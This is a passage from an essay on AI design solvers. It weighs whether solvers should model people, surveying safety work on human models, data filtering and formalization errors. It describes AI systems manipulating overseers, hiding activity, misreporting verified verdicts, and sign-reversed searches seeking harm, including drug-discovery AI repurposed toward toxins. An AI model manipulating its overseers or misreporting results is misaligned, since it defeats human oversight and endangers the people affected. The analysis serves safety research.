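Records of practice may be a better source of the looser principles than interviews. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* compares two guides to responding to a child's math mistake. One came from earlier interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote the other after reading tutoring conversations with replies from both novices and experts. Novices who received GPT-4o's guide came closer to the experts' standard than those who received the interview-based guide. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the researchers compared its scores with ratings from experienced tutors. If the result carries over to engineering, a translator could draft similar guides from a firm's past review decisions.

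### Measuring what the rules leave out

These projects show that rules can help, but not how much judgment the rules leave out. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure this in seven fields (software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor). They assembled 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments, most of them votes and other reader reactions, and set 42 prediction tasks. People made these judgments in the ordinary course of their work or reading, such as when a maintainer merged a code change, a conference accepted a paper, or readers upvoted a joke.

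For each task, the team compared three predictors. A program-based predictor uses only checks a computer can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. A rubric-based predictor adds written criteria, such as whether the change has a single purpose, and a language model scores each text against them. The full model is a language model trained on the texts and the judgments, so it can also pick up patterns nobody has described.

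Accuracy is again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For upvotes on short stories, the programs scored 0.609, the programs and rubrics together 0.665, and the full model 0.792. The share of predictable preference that is articulable is

(rubric score − 0.5) / (full-model score − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%.

The other 43% is the articulability gap. The same calculation for seven of the tasks gives:

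| What the predictors try to predict | Programs alone | Programs and rubrics | Full model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement on a news homepage | 60% | 95% | 5% |
| Whether an agency responds to a public comment | 64% | 88% | 12% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 52% | 85% | 15% |
| Votes for answers to math questions | 40% | 74% | 26% |
| Whether maintainers merge a code change | 26% | 72% | 28% |
| Citations of research papers | 50% | 58% | 42% |
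| Upvotes for short stories | 37% | 57% | 43% |

Spangher and colleagues report that at least 85% of predictable preference can be put into words in software, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61–85% in humor, fiction and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and individual tasks vary more. The share that can't be put into words is 8–26% across mathematics tasks and 8–28% across software tasks. The 28% is for merged code changes, where the full model's score is provisional because the team did not train that model in the standard way.

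Jokes turned out to be fairly easy to explain in words, with criteria such as misdirection, but hard for a program to check. Even in mathematics, automatic checks of correctness predicted little better than chance which answer the asker would accept. Written criteria such as "every inference warranted" did better, so people evidently want more from an answer than correctness.

### Estimating the criteria nobody found

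A gap might only mean that the search for criteria stopped too soon. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic search methods, one of which shows a language model examples of preferred and rejected texts and asks what distinguishes them. They estimated what the searches had missed by adapting a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to species already on the list, few common species can be missing.

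Suppose a fraction μ of the criteria proposed in the last round of a search is new. The method treats μ as the chance that the next proposal will be new too. The team also assumes that searches tend to find valuable criteria first, so the missing ones are worth no more, relative to how often they come up, than those already found. If the search has raised the predictor's score by *G*, the missing criteria can then add at most about

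*G* × μ / (1 − μ).

For story upvotes, *G* was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. That would raise the rubric-based score from 0.665 to 0.674, still far below the full model's 0.792.

The method was inconclusive in four of the ten tasks where the team applied it, because the missing criteria could be valuable enough to close the gap completely. The team also tested the formula by cutting searches short and comparing its limit with what later rounds added. According to the paper's appendix, the limit held at 18 of 30 cutoffs, and at 13 of 16 from the third round onward, although a footnote in the main text gives the overall figure as 30 of 30.

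The formula also cannot rule out a single criterion that is very valuable but rarely comes to mind. To close the gap for stories, such a criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search did. This seems unlikely, but an example cited by Spangher and colleagues shows how much one criterion can help. Experts who sort day-old chicks by sex learn by handling live birds, and none in a 1987 study remembered seeing a simple diagram. About a minute of instruction on one contour raised beginners' accuracy on 18 hard photographs from 60.5% to 84%. A firm should therefore look hard for a rule before it concludes that its reviewers' judgment cannot be written down.

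### How solid are the gaps?

The full model might also have an unfair advantage, because it can learn patterns that have little to do with quality, such as a text's length or the date of a post. The team tried to remove many of these patterns, and after a particularly strict correction, the full model stayed ahead of the rubrics in only 3 of 13 tasks, including story upvotes and citations. The other ten results are inconclusive because this correction also removes real differences in quality. A longer story, for example, may be better partly because it is longer. The large gaps for stories and citations are the best supported.

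Other limits could make the gaps too large or too small. The study used no expert-written rubrics or hand-built checkers, so it did not test the methods that worked for R1 and at Siemens. Swapping the language models that scored the rubrics made little difference, but they were open models such as Llama 3.1 70B, which are much weaker than today's best. A stronger model might apply the same criteria with more understanding. But the full model was even smaller, with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find more preference that the criteria miss.

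Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gaps, but they do not claim that the gaps are tacit knowledge. Ruling out alternatives is weaker evidence than showing that people hold knowledge they cannot state. Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks, which fits Collins's account of collective knowledge. In academic research, 64% of the predictable preference was articulable for prizes, 61% for conference acceptance, and 58% for citations.

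If this pattern holds for physical products, written rules should work best for products like pressure vessels, which a few engineers judge against a standard they have to defend, and worst for products like kettles, which thousands of buyers judge. A press guard is a mixed case because engineers and inspectors decide whether it protects the operator's hands, but operators decide among themselves whether to leave it on.

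### Choosing by the written criteria

A solver picks the design with the highest score, so even a small average gap between the rubrics and the full model can lead to a bad choice. Spangher and colleagues tested both on groups of texts from which people had chosen a favorite. For citations, when the two disagreed about the best paper in a group, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubrics. The size of the gap did not reliably predict how much accuracy was lost by using the rubrics. On a mathematics forum, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but using the rubrics lowered the rate of correct picks by about 7 percentage points for accepted answers and only about 1 for votes.

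The team also had language models write responses to a set of prompts, then ranked the responses with both predictors. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the rubrics' ranking, while the rubrics' top-ranked response was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a story prompt about a necromancer, the rubrics ranked highest a scene with top marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model ranked highest a first-person account with the opposite marks.

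Selecting texts by stated criteria therefore seems to lose more of the unstated preference than selecting by unstated preference loses of the stated criteria. The difference is modest, no people judged these texts, and the team did not train a model to maximize the rubrics. But each choice was among only about twenty texts. A solver that searches millions of designs could lose far more, as happened with guard C.

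### What each placement can carry

The relevant figures for a library of written programs are the table's results for programs alone, which range from 26% to 64%. Engineering may do better, because strength, clearance and cost are easier to compute than the quality of a story. A library for brackets could be nearly complete. Given these figures, a library for guards or kettles would probably leave out things people care about.

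The translator can work with criteria that have to be expressed in words, but it still has to apply them through a solver that accepts only formal problems. It could judge finished designs against the criteria and adjust the objectives until one passes, as SAGA does, although the system would then be optimizing for a language model's opinion. It could also write a new check for each job. If a press operator needs to be able to tell whether a part is sitting properly, the check might require a clear line of sight to the part's front edge on one press and an audible click on another. Spangher and colleagues applied the same programs to every text in a task, so their figures do not measure how much preference such tailored checks could recover, which may be a good deal more.

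A fairly small language model learned from examples what only the full model can predict. That is a reason to consider putting learned scores in the library, like the one Novartis fitted to its chemists' choices, and not only to rely on human reviewers. The case for reviewers is stronger than the case for learned scores when there are too few examples to learn from, or when a new design differs from all of them.

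Written rules may also need reviewers to work. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. They also cite a test of clinical skill in which experienced clinicians got higher overall ratings than trainees but lower checklist scores. A translator that graded designs by checklist could likewise prefer a beginner's guard to an expert's.

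### A comparable study of press guards

All of this evidence about gaps comes from texts. To measure the gap for press guards, researchers would need drawings or 3D models of many guards, along with details of the press, the task and the pace of work. They would also need to know whether safety engineers approved each guard and what happened to it in use, including how often operators removed it. Approval data alone would show how well a system predicts reviewers' decisions, but the reviewers might all have missed the same fault.

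The rules should get a fairer test than they did in the text study. Safety engineers should write some of the criteria, programmers should build simulators by hand, and a language model should be able to ask questions about each workshop. The full model would also need careful checks, since it might learn that reviewers approve anything drawn on a certain senior engineer's template. Several reviewers should judge the same guards independently, some of them twice, to separate shared standards from personal taste and inconsistency.

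Sample size would be a serious problem. One of Spangher and colleagues' tasks had only 72 comedy sketches, so the score was uncertain by about 0.13 either way, more than most of the gaps they were trying to measure. Few factories have records of even 72 guards, so insurers or regulators would probably have to combine data from many factories. The study should also include new guards, like guard C, from a solver that has optimized against the written rules, and people should test them in use.

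Finally, the researchers should test the predictors on factories that contributed no training data. If the full model beats the rules only in factories whose records it was trained on, the knowledge missing from the rules is probably specific to each factory. A shared library or a translator trained on other factories' records is then unlikely to contain it, so someone who knows the workshop will have to supply it.

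## When knowledge about people and hazards becomes a human model

A workshop foreman might tell the translator that a guard may add no more than one second per cycle, or he might hand over two years of records showing who unbolted which guard and when. Either would help the solver find a better guard, but the records would also show it how particular people behave when they are tired or in a hurry. Somewhere between these two kinds of information, the solver stops being human-blind. To decide how much information to give it, developers need to know what makes a human model dangerous.

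### Manipulation and bugs

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant extend their argument about independent audits from designs that people inspect to actions nobody asked the system to take, such as breaking into a secure computer, hiding its activity or manipulating the people in charge. A good psychological model makes all of these easier because the system can use it to predict what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant think there is very little difference between a system that has accurate models of people and one that uses those models to manipulate them.

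Their argument about bugs applies even if the developers have a sound theory of safe AI. Programmers make mistakes, so the system they build will differ somewhat from the one they designed, and every system close to the intended design should therefore be safe too. A bug can change how a system's knowledge affects what it does. If the system knows only about puzzles, the bug will probably affect only puzzles, but the worst outcomes are much worse if it knows what people value.

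In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example, developers intend a limited task, but their mistakes produce a system that pursues some objective without limit and with its sign reversed. A puzzle solver with this fault would avoid solving puzzles, but a system with an accurate measure of what people want would look for whatever they want least, and a more accurate measure would make it better at finding it.

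The press guard shows the same effect on a small scale. Suppose an inspector rejects any guard that stops less than 95% of injuries when in place, and a reversed sign makes the solver maximize injuries within that limit. Without data on removals, the solver will return a guard that stops exactly 95%. The delay doesn't affect its score, so suppose it is half a second, as with guard B. The guard then leaves 6.9 injuries per million cycles. A solver with the library's table of removal rates will choose a four-second delay, because operators leave such guards off for 30% of cycles. This raises the total to 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 5 = 33.5 injuries, almost five times as many, and the guard still passes the inspection.

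Kumar and Garrabrant also list some less obvious risks. If a system cares about people's values, an outsider could try to control it by threatening what they value. A very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. And a system that predicts goal-directed people may end up with parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk. They conclude that developers should either model humans very well or not at all, and should decide early.

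### Garrabrant and Shah on where to draw the line

In 2021, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a long conversation about this choice. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since the essay. He now thought a system without them would be easier to check.

Suppose researchers can see roughly what a system is thinking about. If developers forbid all modeling of people, they only have to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, which Garrabrant thought might be possible after twenty years of work. If they allow the system to model people in order to help them, they have to distinguish that from modeling people in order to manipulate them. The two draw on much the same knowledge, and Garrabrant saw no hope of telling them apart reliably.

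Shah agreed that human modeling brings a system closer to manipulation and makes it harder to oversee, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He preferred to think of human modeling as a scale from 0 to 10, and thought a system's position on it depends mainly on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A system that plans marketing campaigns has to model customers however it is trained, while one that solves physics problems doesn't have to model people even if physicists grade its answers. By this reasoning, a solver for brackets can stay close to zero, but a solver for press guards can't avoid considering operators because they are part of its task.

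Garrabrant objected that how much the grades depend on human psychology varies with what the graders look at. If they grade only results, such as whether a predicted measurement was right, their grades can be fairly independent of it. But several prominent safety proposals also have people judge the reasoning behind a result, to catch a system that reaches good answers in unacceptable ways. There seems to be no human-independent standard for such judgments, so they contain a lot of information about the people who make them, which the system can learn.

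Shah provisionally accepted this for systems that do physics. He suggested that feedback on reasoning might increase the human information in such a system tenfold, though he admitted he had made up that number. He suggested it would add only about 1% in sales or marketing, where the task already requires so much human information. He later acknowledged that his initial claim had been stronger.

Each kind of feedback therefore carries a risk for a solver's developers. If safety engineers comment on how the solver reasons about guards, they teach it about operators and about themselves. If they grade only the finished guards, it may learn to reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant compared this second approach to running an evolutionary process to discover how reasoning works. He considered the two risks too different to rank with confidence and wanted researchers to study both.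 Feedback on a solver's results is at least easy to provide, since a program can often do the grading.

Shah thought that leaving out human models would lower the risk from systems somewhat smarter than people, because a system has to understand people to deceive them. He was more worried about leaving them out of far more capable systems. Such a system might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly, but nobody would have trained it to do what people want.

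Garrabrant and Shah both doubted that attempts to build powerful AI without human models would succeed. Garrabrant still wanted much more research on the approach because he was pessimistic about the alternatives. Shah preferred to put the effort into oversight, though he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### Why shared information is too crude a test

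To enforce any such line, developers need a way to measure how much a solver knows about people. An obvious candidate is mutual information, which Kumar and Garrabrant use in their argument about audits. Its formula is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* in bits and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known.

Suppose half the presses in a factory have guard A, which is off for 30% of cycles, and half have guard B, which is off for 2%. Overall, guards are off for 16% of cycles. Learning which guard a press has gives 0.12 bits of information about whether the guard is off, reducing the uncertainty from 0.63 bits to 0.51. If operators' gloves come in eight equally common sizes, learning someone's glove size gives 3 bits of information about their hand, more than twenty times as much. Yet glove sizes are of little use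 for manipulating anyone, while the 0.12 bits are enough to reverse the choice of guard.

Shared information also includes knowledge that isn't really about people. A solver's figure for the strength of steel matches what engineers believe because both come from the same physics. In the discussion that followed the conversation, Donald Hobson suggested counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. This would exclude the strength of steel but still include glove sizes.

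The measure also doesn't reflect whether a system can use the information. An encrypted personnel file contains nearly as much information about the staff as a readable one, but it is useless to a solver that can't break the encryption. Mutual information also requires a probability distribution, and a finished solver with one fixed set of weights doesn't supply one. Even with a distribution, it is too hard to compute for anything this complex. Garrabrant said he had never meant it as the actual test. He thought the right concept might be a "logical" kind of mutual information that nobody has defined yet.

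He did describe a similar but cruder method. To keep a credit-scoring model from relying on race, developers can train a second program to predict applicants' race from the model's internal state, then adjust the model until the predictions fail. Developers could try the same method to keep a solver from relying on facts about operators. Garrabrant thought a test for human modeling would have to be much better than this, and a failed prediction shows only that one particular program couldn't find the information.

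### A whitelist for models of minds

Developers could list what a system may know about people instead of measuring what it does know. This is the idea behind AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie", where a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines the behaviorist type as one whose developers have prevented it from modeling minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows. For press guards, the whitelist might include a table of how often operators remove them but exclude anything that represents an operator's beliefs or plans. Such an AI could still be extremely good with materials and machines.

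Arbital outlines two ways to build one. A more ambitious system would detect when a problem was becoming one about minds and switch to one of the permitted models. A more modest system would use only algorithms that its developers understand, could not improve itself, and would be poor at modeling people because of how the developers had shaped it. Drexler's audited curricula are closer to the modest version.

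Under a whitelist, someone or something has to recognize every attempt to model a human, including indirect attempts through things that humans have affected. Humans affect almost everything in a factory. The wear on a guard's bolts, the pause between cycles and the share of ruined parts all depend on what operators do, so a solver that predicts how fast the bolts wear is also predicting how often somebody removes the guard.

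People could approve each new subject by hand, but Arbital warns that a system might propose one every second. That makes 86,400 a day. At one minute each, the approvals would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

A commenter on the article doubts that developers would accept such a large loss of ability for safety. The commenter also questions the benefit, because an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely on human-blindness alone. But developers who can't yet tell whether a system has such a flaw may still prefer one that would be less able to deceive them.

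### STEM AI and the models it might build

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version closer to the solver, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which show something of what a model is computing, to make sure its computation concerns only those problems.

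His main objection is that a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create other models that reason about the world outside. Suppose the factory asks a solver for a press controller that ruins as few parts as possible, and the solver returns a small program that keeps learning after it is installed. The solver considered only forces and timings, but the controller observes thousands of cycles a day. It may build a human model that the solver never had, learning that operators rush before lunch, or that they stop reporting faults if the controller makes them wait after each report.

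Every proposal Hubinger reviews has trouble passing its safety guarantees on to models that the system creates, but he considers the problem especially serious for STEM AI. As possible remedies, he suggests that developers could try to prevent the system from producing anything that searches for ways to reach a goal, or they could make sure that any such part is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's later consequences. A translator-solver system could also adopt a simpler rule that lets the solver return finished designs but never programs that learn. That would exclude the controller and many useful products.

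Hubinger thinks a sandboxed system could still bring enormous benefits, such as curing diseases. But it could not help researchers align later AI systems with human intentions, since this work requires thinking about people. Its technology might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

### From a time limit to a simulated operator

A press-guard solver could receive information about people in several forms, ranging from a single number to a simulated person. A limit on delay reveals the least. From a limit of one second, the solver can infer that somebody objects to waiting, but not who or why, or what would happen after two seconds. The knowledge behind the number stays with whoever chose it, so the solver could use up the whole second without benefiting the operators, but it couldn't anticipate how anyone would react.

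A table of removal rates gives the solver a little more. The solver can use it to predict what people will do, so by a strict definition the table is already a human model, though a very weak one. It lets the solver trade protection against removals, but with a reversed sign the solver could also exploit removals. The table covers only the average response to delay. It contains nothing about individuals or other reasons for removing a guard, which is why guard C got through. Developers can also remove the labels, so the solver receives only a curve relating one number to another.

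A statistical predictor of who removes guards is a much bigger step. It might use an operator's experience, shift and supervisor to estimate the probability that they will remove a particular guard. Suppose experienced operators leave guard A off for 45% of cycles and new operators for 5%, while everyone leaves guard B off for 2%. If five in eight operators are experienced, the average for guard A is still 30%. But for new operators, guard A results in 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1, or about 6 injuries per million cycles, compared with 6.9 for guard B.

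A solver that minimizes injuries would therefore give the slow guard to new operators. They may accept it only because they are afraid to complain, so the solver would exploit their position even without a bug or bad intention. It would also do them little good in the long run, because guard A leaves about 46 injuries once they behave like their experienced colleagues. If the predictor includes supervisors, the solver could also find where nobody checks the guards.

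A simulated operator would predict what a person sees, thinks and does with any guard. It would be the most useful item in the library, and it might well have caught the problem with guard C, because it would try to look at the die. But the solver could also test ten thousand warning labels on the simulated operator and keep the one most likely to make a worker accept a dangerous machine. The solver could use a simulated inspector to rehearse its own audit. A sufficiently detailed simulation would also raise the question of whether it could suffer.

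None of the authors discusses press guards, but their general positions suggest where each would draw the line:

| What the solver receives | Garrabrant | Shah | Arbital | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on delay | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Table of removal rates | Exclude | Allow | Allow if whitelisted | Allow as an unlabeled curve |
| Predictor of who removes guards | Exclude | Allow with close oversight | Probably exclude | Exclude |
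| Simulated operator | Exclude | Avoid unless oversight is very strong | Exclude | Exclude |

Garrabrant, Shah and Hubinger differ most on the table of removal rates. Garrabrant's rule is easy to enforce only if it has no exceptions, so he would probably exclude even this weak human model. For Shah, the table adds little to what the task already requires. Hubinger's test is what the system thinks about, so an unlabeled curve is acceptable until the solver works out what it describes.

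Garrabrant's strict line has little downside in this example, because a one-second limit also leads to guard B. But a limit is generally less precise than a table. A one-second limit rejects a guard that adds 1.1 seconds, however well the guard protects, and it works only if whoever set it knew roughly how long operators will wait.

### Hazard scores

Hazard knowledge is knowledge of how a design or substance can cause harm, such as a toxicity score. It can be dangerous even though it contains no model of anyone's mind. A solver with a toxicity score is still human-blind, because it can predict a molecule's effect on the liver but not how a person will behave. But the score has much the same weakness as an accurate measure of human values, because reversing its sign makes a search that avoided harm seek it instead. In 2022, drug discovery researchers showed that AI built to find medicines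 could be made to propose highly toxic molecules.

The main worry with human models is what the system itself might do. A toxicity score could also go wrong through a bug, but a user or a thief could deliberately reverse it, so it matters who has access.

The form of the knowledge also matters. Suppose a library only reports whether a molecule is among the most toxic 20% of a million candidates. Someone who reverses this test gets a list of 200,000 molecules with no indication of which are the worst. If the library returns a precise score, they can identify the most toxic ones immediately. Unfortunately, the precise score is also better for honest work, because the solver can use it to check whether a change has made a promising drug slightly safer.

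Hazard knowledge needs more protection in some fields than in others. A simulator of hand injuries in a press would be of little use to an attacker, so a company could share it widely, as regulators already share their rules on safe distances.

### Removing hazard knowledge from training data

Keeping hazard knowledge out of a model that learns from large amounts of text is harder than deleting a score from a library. Several teams tried it in 2025 and 2026, and their experiments are also some of the best evidence on whether developers could keep knowledge about people out of a capable solver.

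In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text related to biological threats. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. On one version of a biothreat knowledge test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team saw no loss on unrelated subjects.

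Hazardous facts can also occur in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) point out that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English text. They therefore filtered individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect of token filtering grew with model size.

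Filtering training data is less effective when a skill depends on general ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its model's training data. The model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the company's previous model. A model very good at programming can presumably work out much of what the missing documents would have taught it.

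### Does the knowledge come back?

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models further on biothreat text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filter for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the bigger obstacle, since the one they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create.

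Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models closer to a scientific solver. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of their mutations, while performance on other proteins stayed largely the same. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost about $80 in computing time.

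In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make removed knowledge harder to restore. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With filtering alone, a model with about a billion parameters needed 0.1 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. With the extra steps, it needed 2.1 million, about 20 times as many, but it also lost slightly more of its ability in biology, the nearest subject, than with filtering alone. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

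These tests involve an attacker who retrains the model, which a company can prevent by restricting access to its solver. For a translator-solver system, it matters more that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biological threats when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. A solver trained without knowledge of operators could likewise use that knowledge if a problem or a library entry supplied it, so developers also have to control what the solver receives after training.

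Knowledge about people would probably be harder to filter out than hazard knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing toxic language. Most novels, news reports and emails describe human behavior, and manuals describe what users do wrong. Filtering out all this would leave very little ordinary text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated environments instead, and a solver that needs only equations, simulations and proofs could be a good candidate for that.

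If developers do need some human text, they will mislabel part of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) offers a partial solution. During training, its method directs knowledge of one subject into a designated set of parameters, which developers can then remove. In a model trained on Wikipedia, removing knowledge of biology this way damaged knowledge of other subjects less than filtering did. Unlabeled biology articles also mostly affected the designated parameters. Testing such methods on knowledge about people would take time, because experiments with training data can be expensive, error-prone and slow (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

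### Who holds the knowledge and what searches over it

The danger of knowledge also depends on how intensively its holder searches for ways to use it. A safety engineer who knows the removal rates applies them to a few designs. A translator uses them to choose a limit, perhaps after comparing a few possibilities. A solver with the rates in its library may score millions of guards against them, so it is the most likely to find any error or loophole.

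This favors keeping knowledge about people with the translator and the reviewers. Either can turn what they know about operators into a one-second limit and withhold the rest from the solver. The translator is riskier because it may also use its knowledge on its own assessors. A company that wants the library to contain more than limits can at least restrict the entries to averages, leave out individuals, and remove the labels.

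Hazard knowledge is different because reviewers can't reliably tell from a molecule's structure that it is toxic, so they need a test or a computed score. A translator would be a poor place for detailed hazard knowledge, because a user might talk it into revealing that knowledge. A library is easier to secure, since its owner can restrict access, log every request, and prevent users from changing the sign of a score. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for language models, with a separate database of sensitive knowledge that only trusted users' requests can reach.

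The solver would still be searching over the score. To avoid this, a company could run the toxicity test as a separate program after the solver has finished, and return only a pass or a fail. Each answer gives the solver at most one bit of information, and restarting it between jobs prevents the bits from accumulating. However, the solver wastes work on molecules that fail. If 20% of its best molecules are toxic, it will need 1.25 attempts on average to find one that passes. If 99% are toxic, as might happen in a class where strong drugs are nearly always toxic, it will need 100, and the company may be tempted to give it the score.

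## Whether a missing requirement is noticed in time

A company can decide who should hold a toxicity score only after somebody realizes that toxicity matters. If nobody does, the formal problem will omit it, and the solver will return the strongest molecule it can find, even if it is toxic. Operators' patience can be left out in the same way. The translator may have read about it, the library may contain a table of removal rates, and a reviewer may have seen guards that operators had removed, but the solver will still choose guard A if none of this reaches the formal problem. The best time to notice a missing requirement is before the solver runs, when adding it may take only one more line.

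### Formalize, decide, narrate

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the work of a language model and a solver into three steps. First, a language model formalizes the user's question as a logical formula. The solver then decides whether anything can satisfy the formula, and returns a verdict with a certificate that a separate program can check. Finally, a language model narrates the verdict, turning it into the answer the user reads.

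Suppose the engineer asks whether a finger can reach the dies while the ram is moving. The translator writes a formula that describes a finger-sized object passing through the guard to the dies during the stroke. If the solver finds such a path, the path is the certificate, because a program can trace it and confirm that it gets through. If there is no path, the verdict is "unsatisfiable", which means that the guard works, and the certificate is a proof that rules out every path.

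The certificate covers only the formula. If the translator entered a finger's thickness as an inch instead of half an inch, the proof would still be valid, but real fingers would fit through the guard. The certificate also doesn't stop the narrator from misreporting the verdict. Suppose formalization is right 80% of the time, the solver 99% and narration 95%, and their errors are independent. The user then gets a correct answer about 75% of the time. A perfect certificate for the middle step raises this only to 76%. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested combinatorial problems and traced essentially every wrong answer that a sound solver gave to the formalization.

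Huang and Deng found that, under adversarial conditions, open language models often gave users a conclusion that contradicted the verified verdict. Their remedy is to have an ordinary program, instead of the language model, read the verified verdict and print the conclusion that follows from it, such as "No finger of this size can reach the dies." They also show that a monitor able to catch every reversed conclusion would have to compute the right one itself, so it could print that conclusion directly instead of checking the model's.

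A program can write the answer only if the answer follows mechanically from the solver's verdict. It can print "Guard A has the lowest score, 1 injury per million cycles, assuming that the guard is always in place", but it can't explain why the engineer should want guard A. If a language model shortens this to "Guard A is the safest", it makes a claim that the solver never checked and drops the assumption that might have made the engineer stop and think. The program can print that assumption only if somebody recorded it with the score.

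### Mistranslated or never mentioned

A formal problem can admit too much or too little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives exact definitions, which carry over to designs. If *I* is the set of designs that the user would accept and *F* is the set that the formal problem admits, then the formal problem is

sound if *F* ⊆ *I*, and complete if *I* ⊆ *F*.

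A problem that allows guard C, the steel cover that hides the die, is unsound. A problem that limits the delay to one second is incomplete if operators would use a guard that adds 1.1 seconds. No program can fully check either property, because only the user knows what is in *I*. Tacit knowledge makes checking harder, because even the user may not know whether a design belongs in *I* until they see it.

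Some of these errors are mistranslations, as when the foreman asks for a delay of at most one second and the translator writes "at least". Anyone who compares the request with the formal problem can find that mistake. But if nobody mentioned the delay, the comparison won't reveal that it is missing, because the request and the formal problem agree.

Many omissions fall between these cases because any expert would take the missing requirement for granted. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to formulate the problem of maximizing water flow through a network of reservoirs. The description didn't say that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it, and the model left this constraint out. When they had the model identify the type of problem first, it included the constraint. A translator can recover requirements that textbooks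 attach to a familiar type of problem. It might recover "operators remove slow guards" this way, but not how slow is too slow for a particular workshop.

A system can also lose a requirement that somebody stated. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns descriptions of robots working near people into properties a program can test. Before translating, a language model discards requirements that the formal model cannot express, such as those about unobservable properties or qualitative intentions. Of the 71 requirements that the team listed by hand for three scenarios, 52 were suitable for formal checking. The filter makes sense for a system that produces only formal properties, but it would probably discard "operators must find the guard acceptable". A translator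 should therefore send the discarded requirements to a reviewer.

### What the benchmarks test

Most formalization benchmarks test for mistranslation. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. For each one, an AI agent had to write a specification of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The team then ran the specification on cases with known answers, and it passed only if it accepted every good case and rejected every bad one. Many of the bad cases came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had written to break one another's programs.

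In the paper's simplest example, a program must find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A reasonable-looking specification that only requires the number to be at the reported place would accept any of the three 20s in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.

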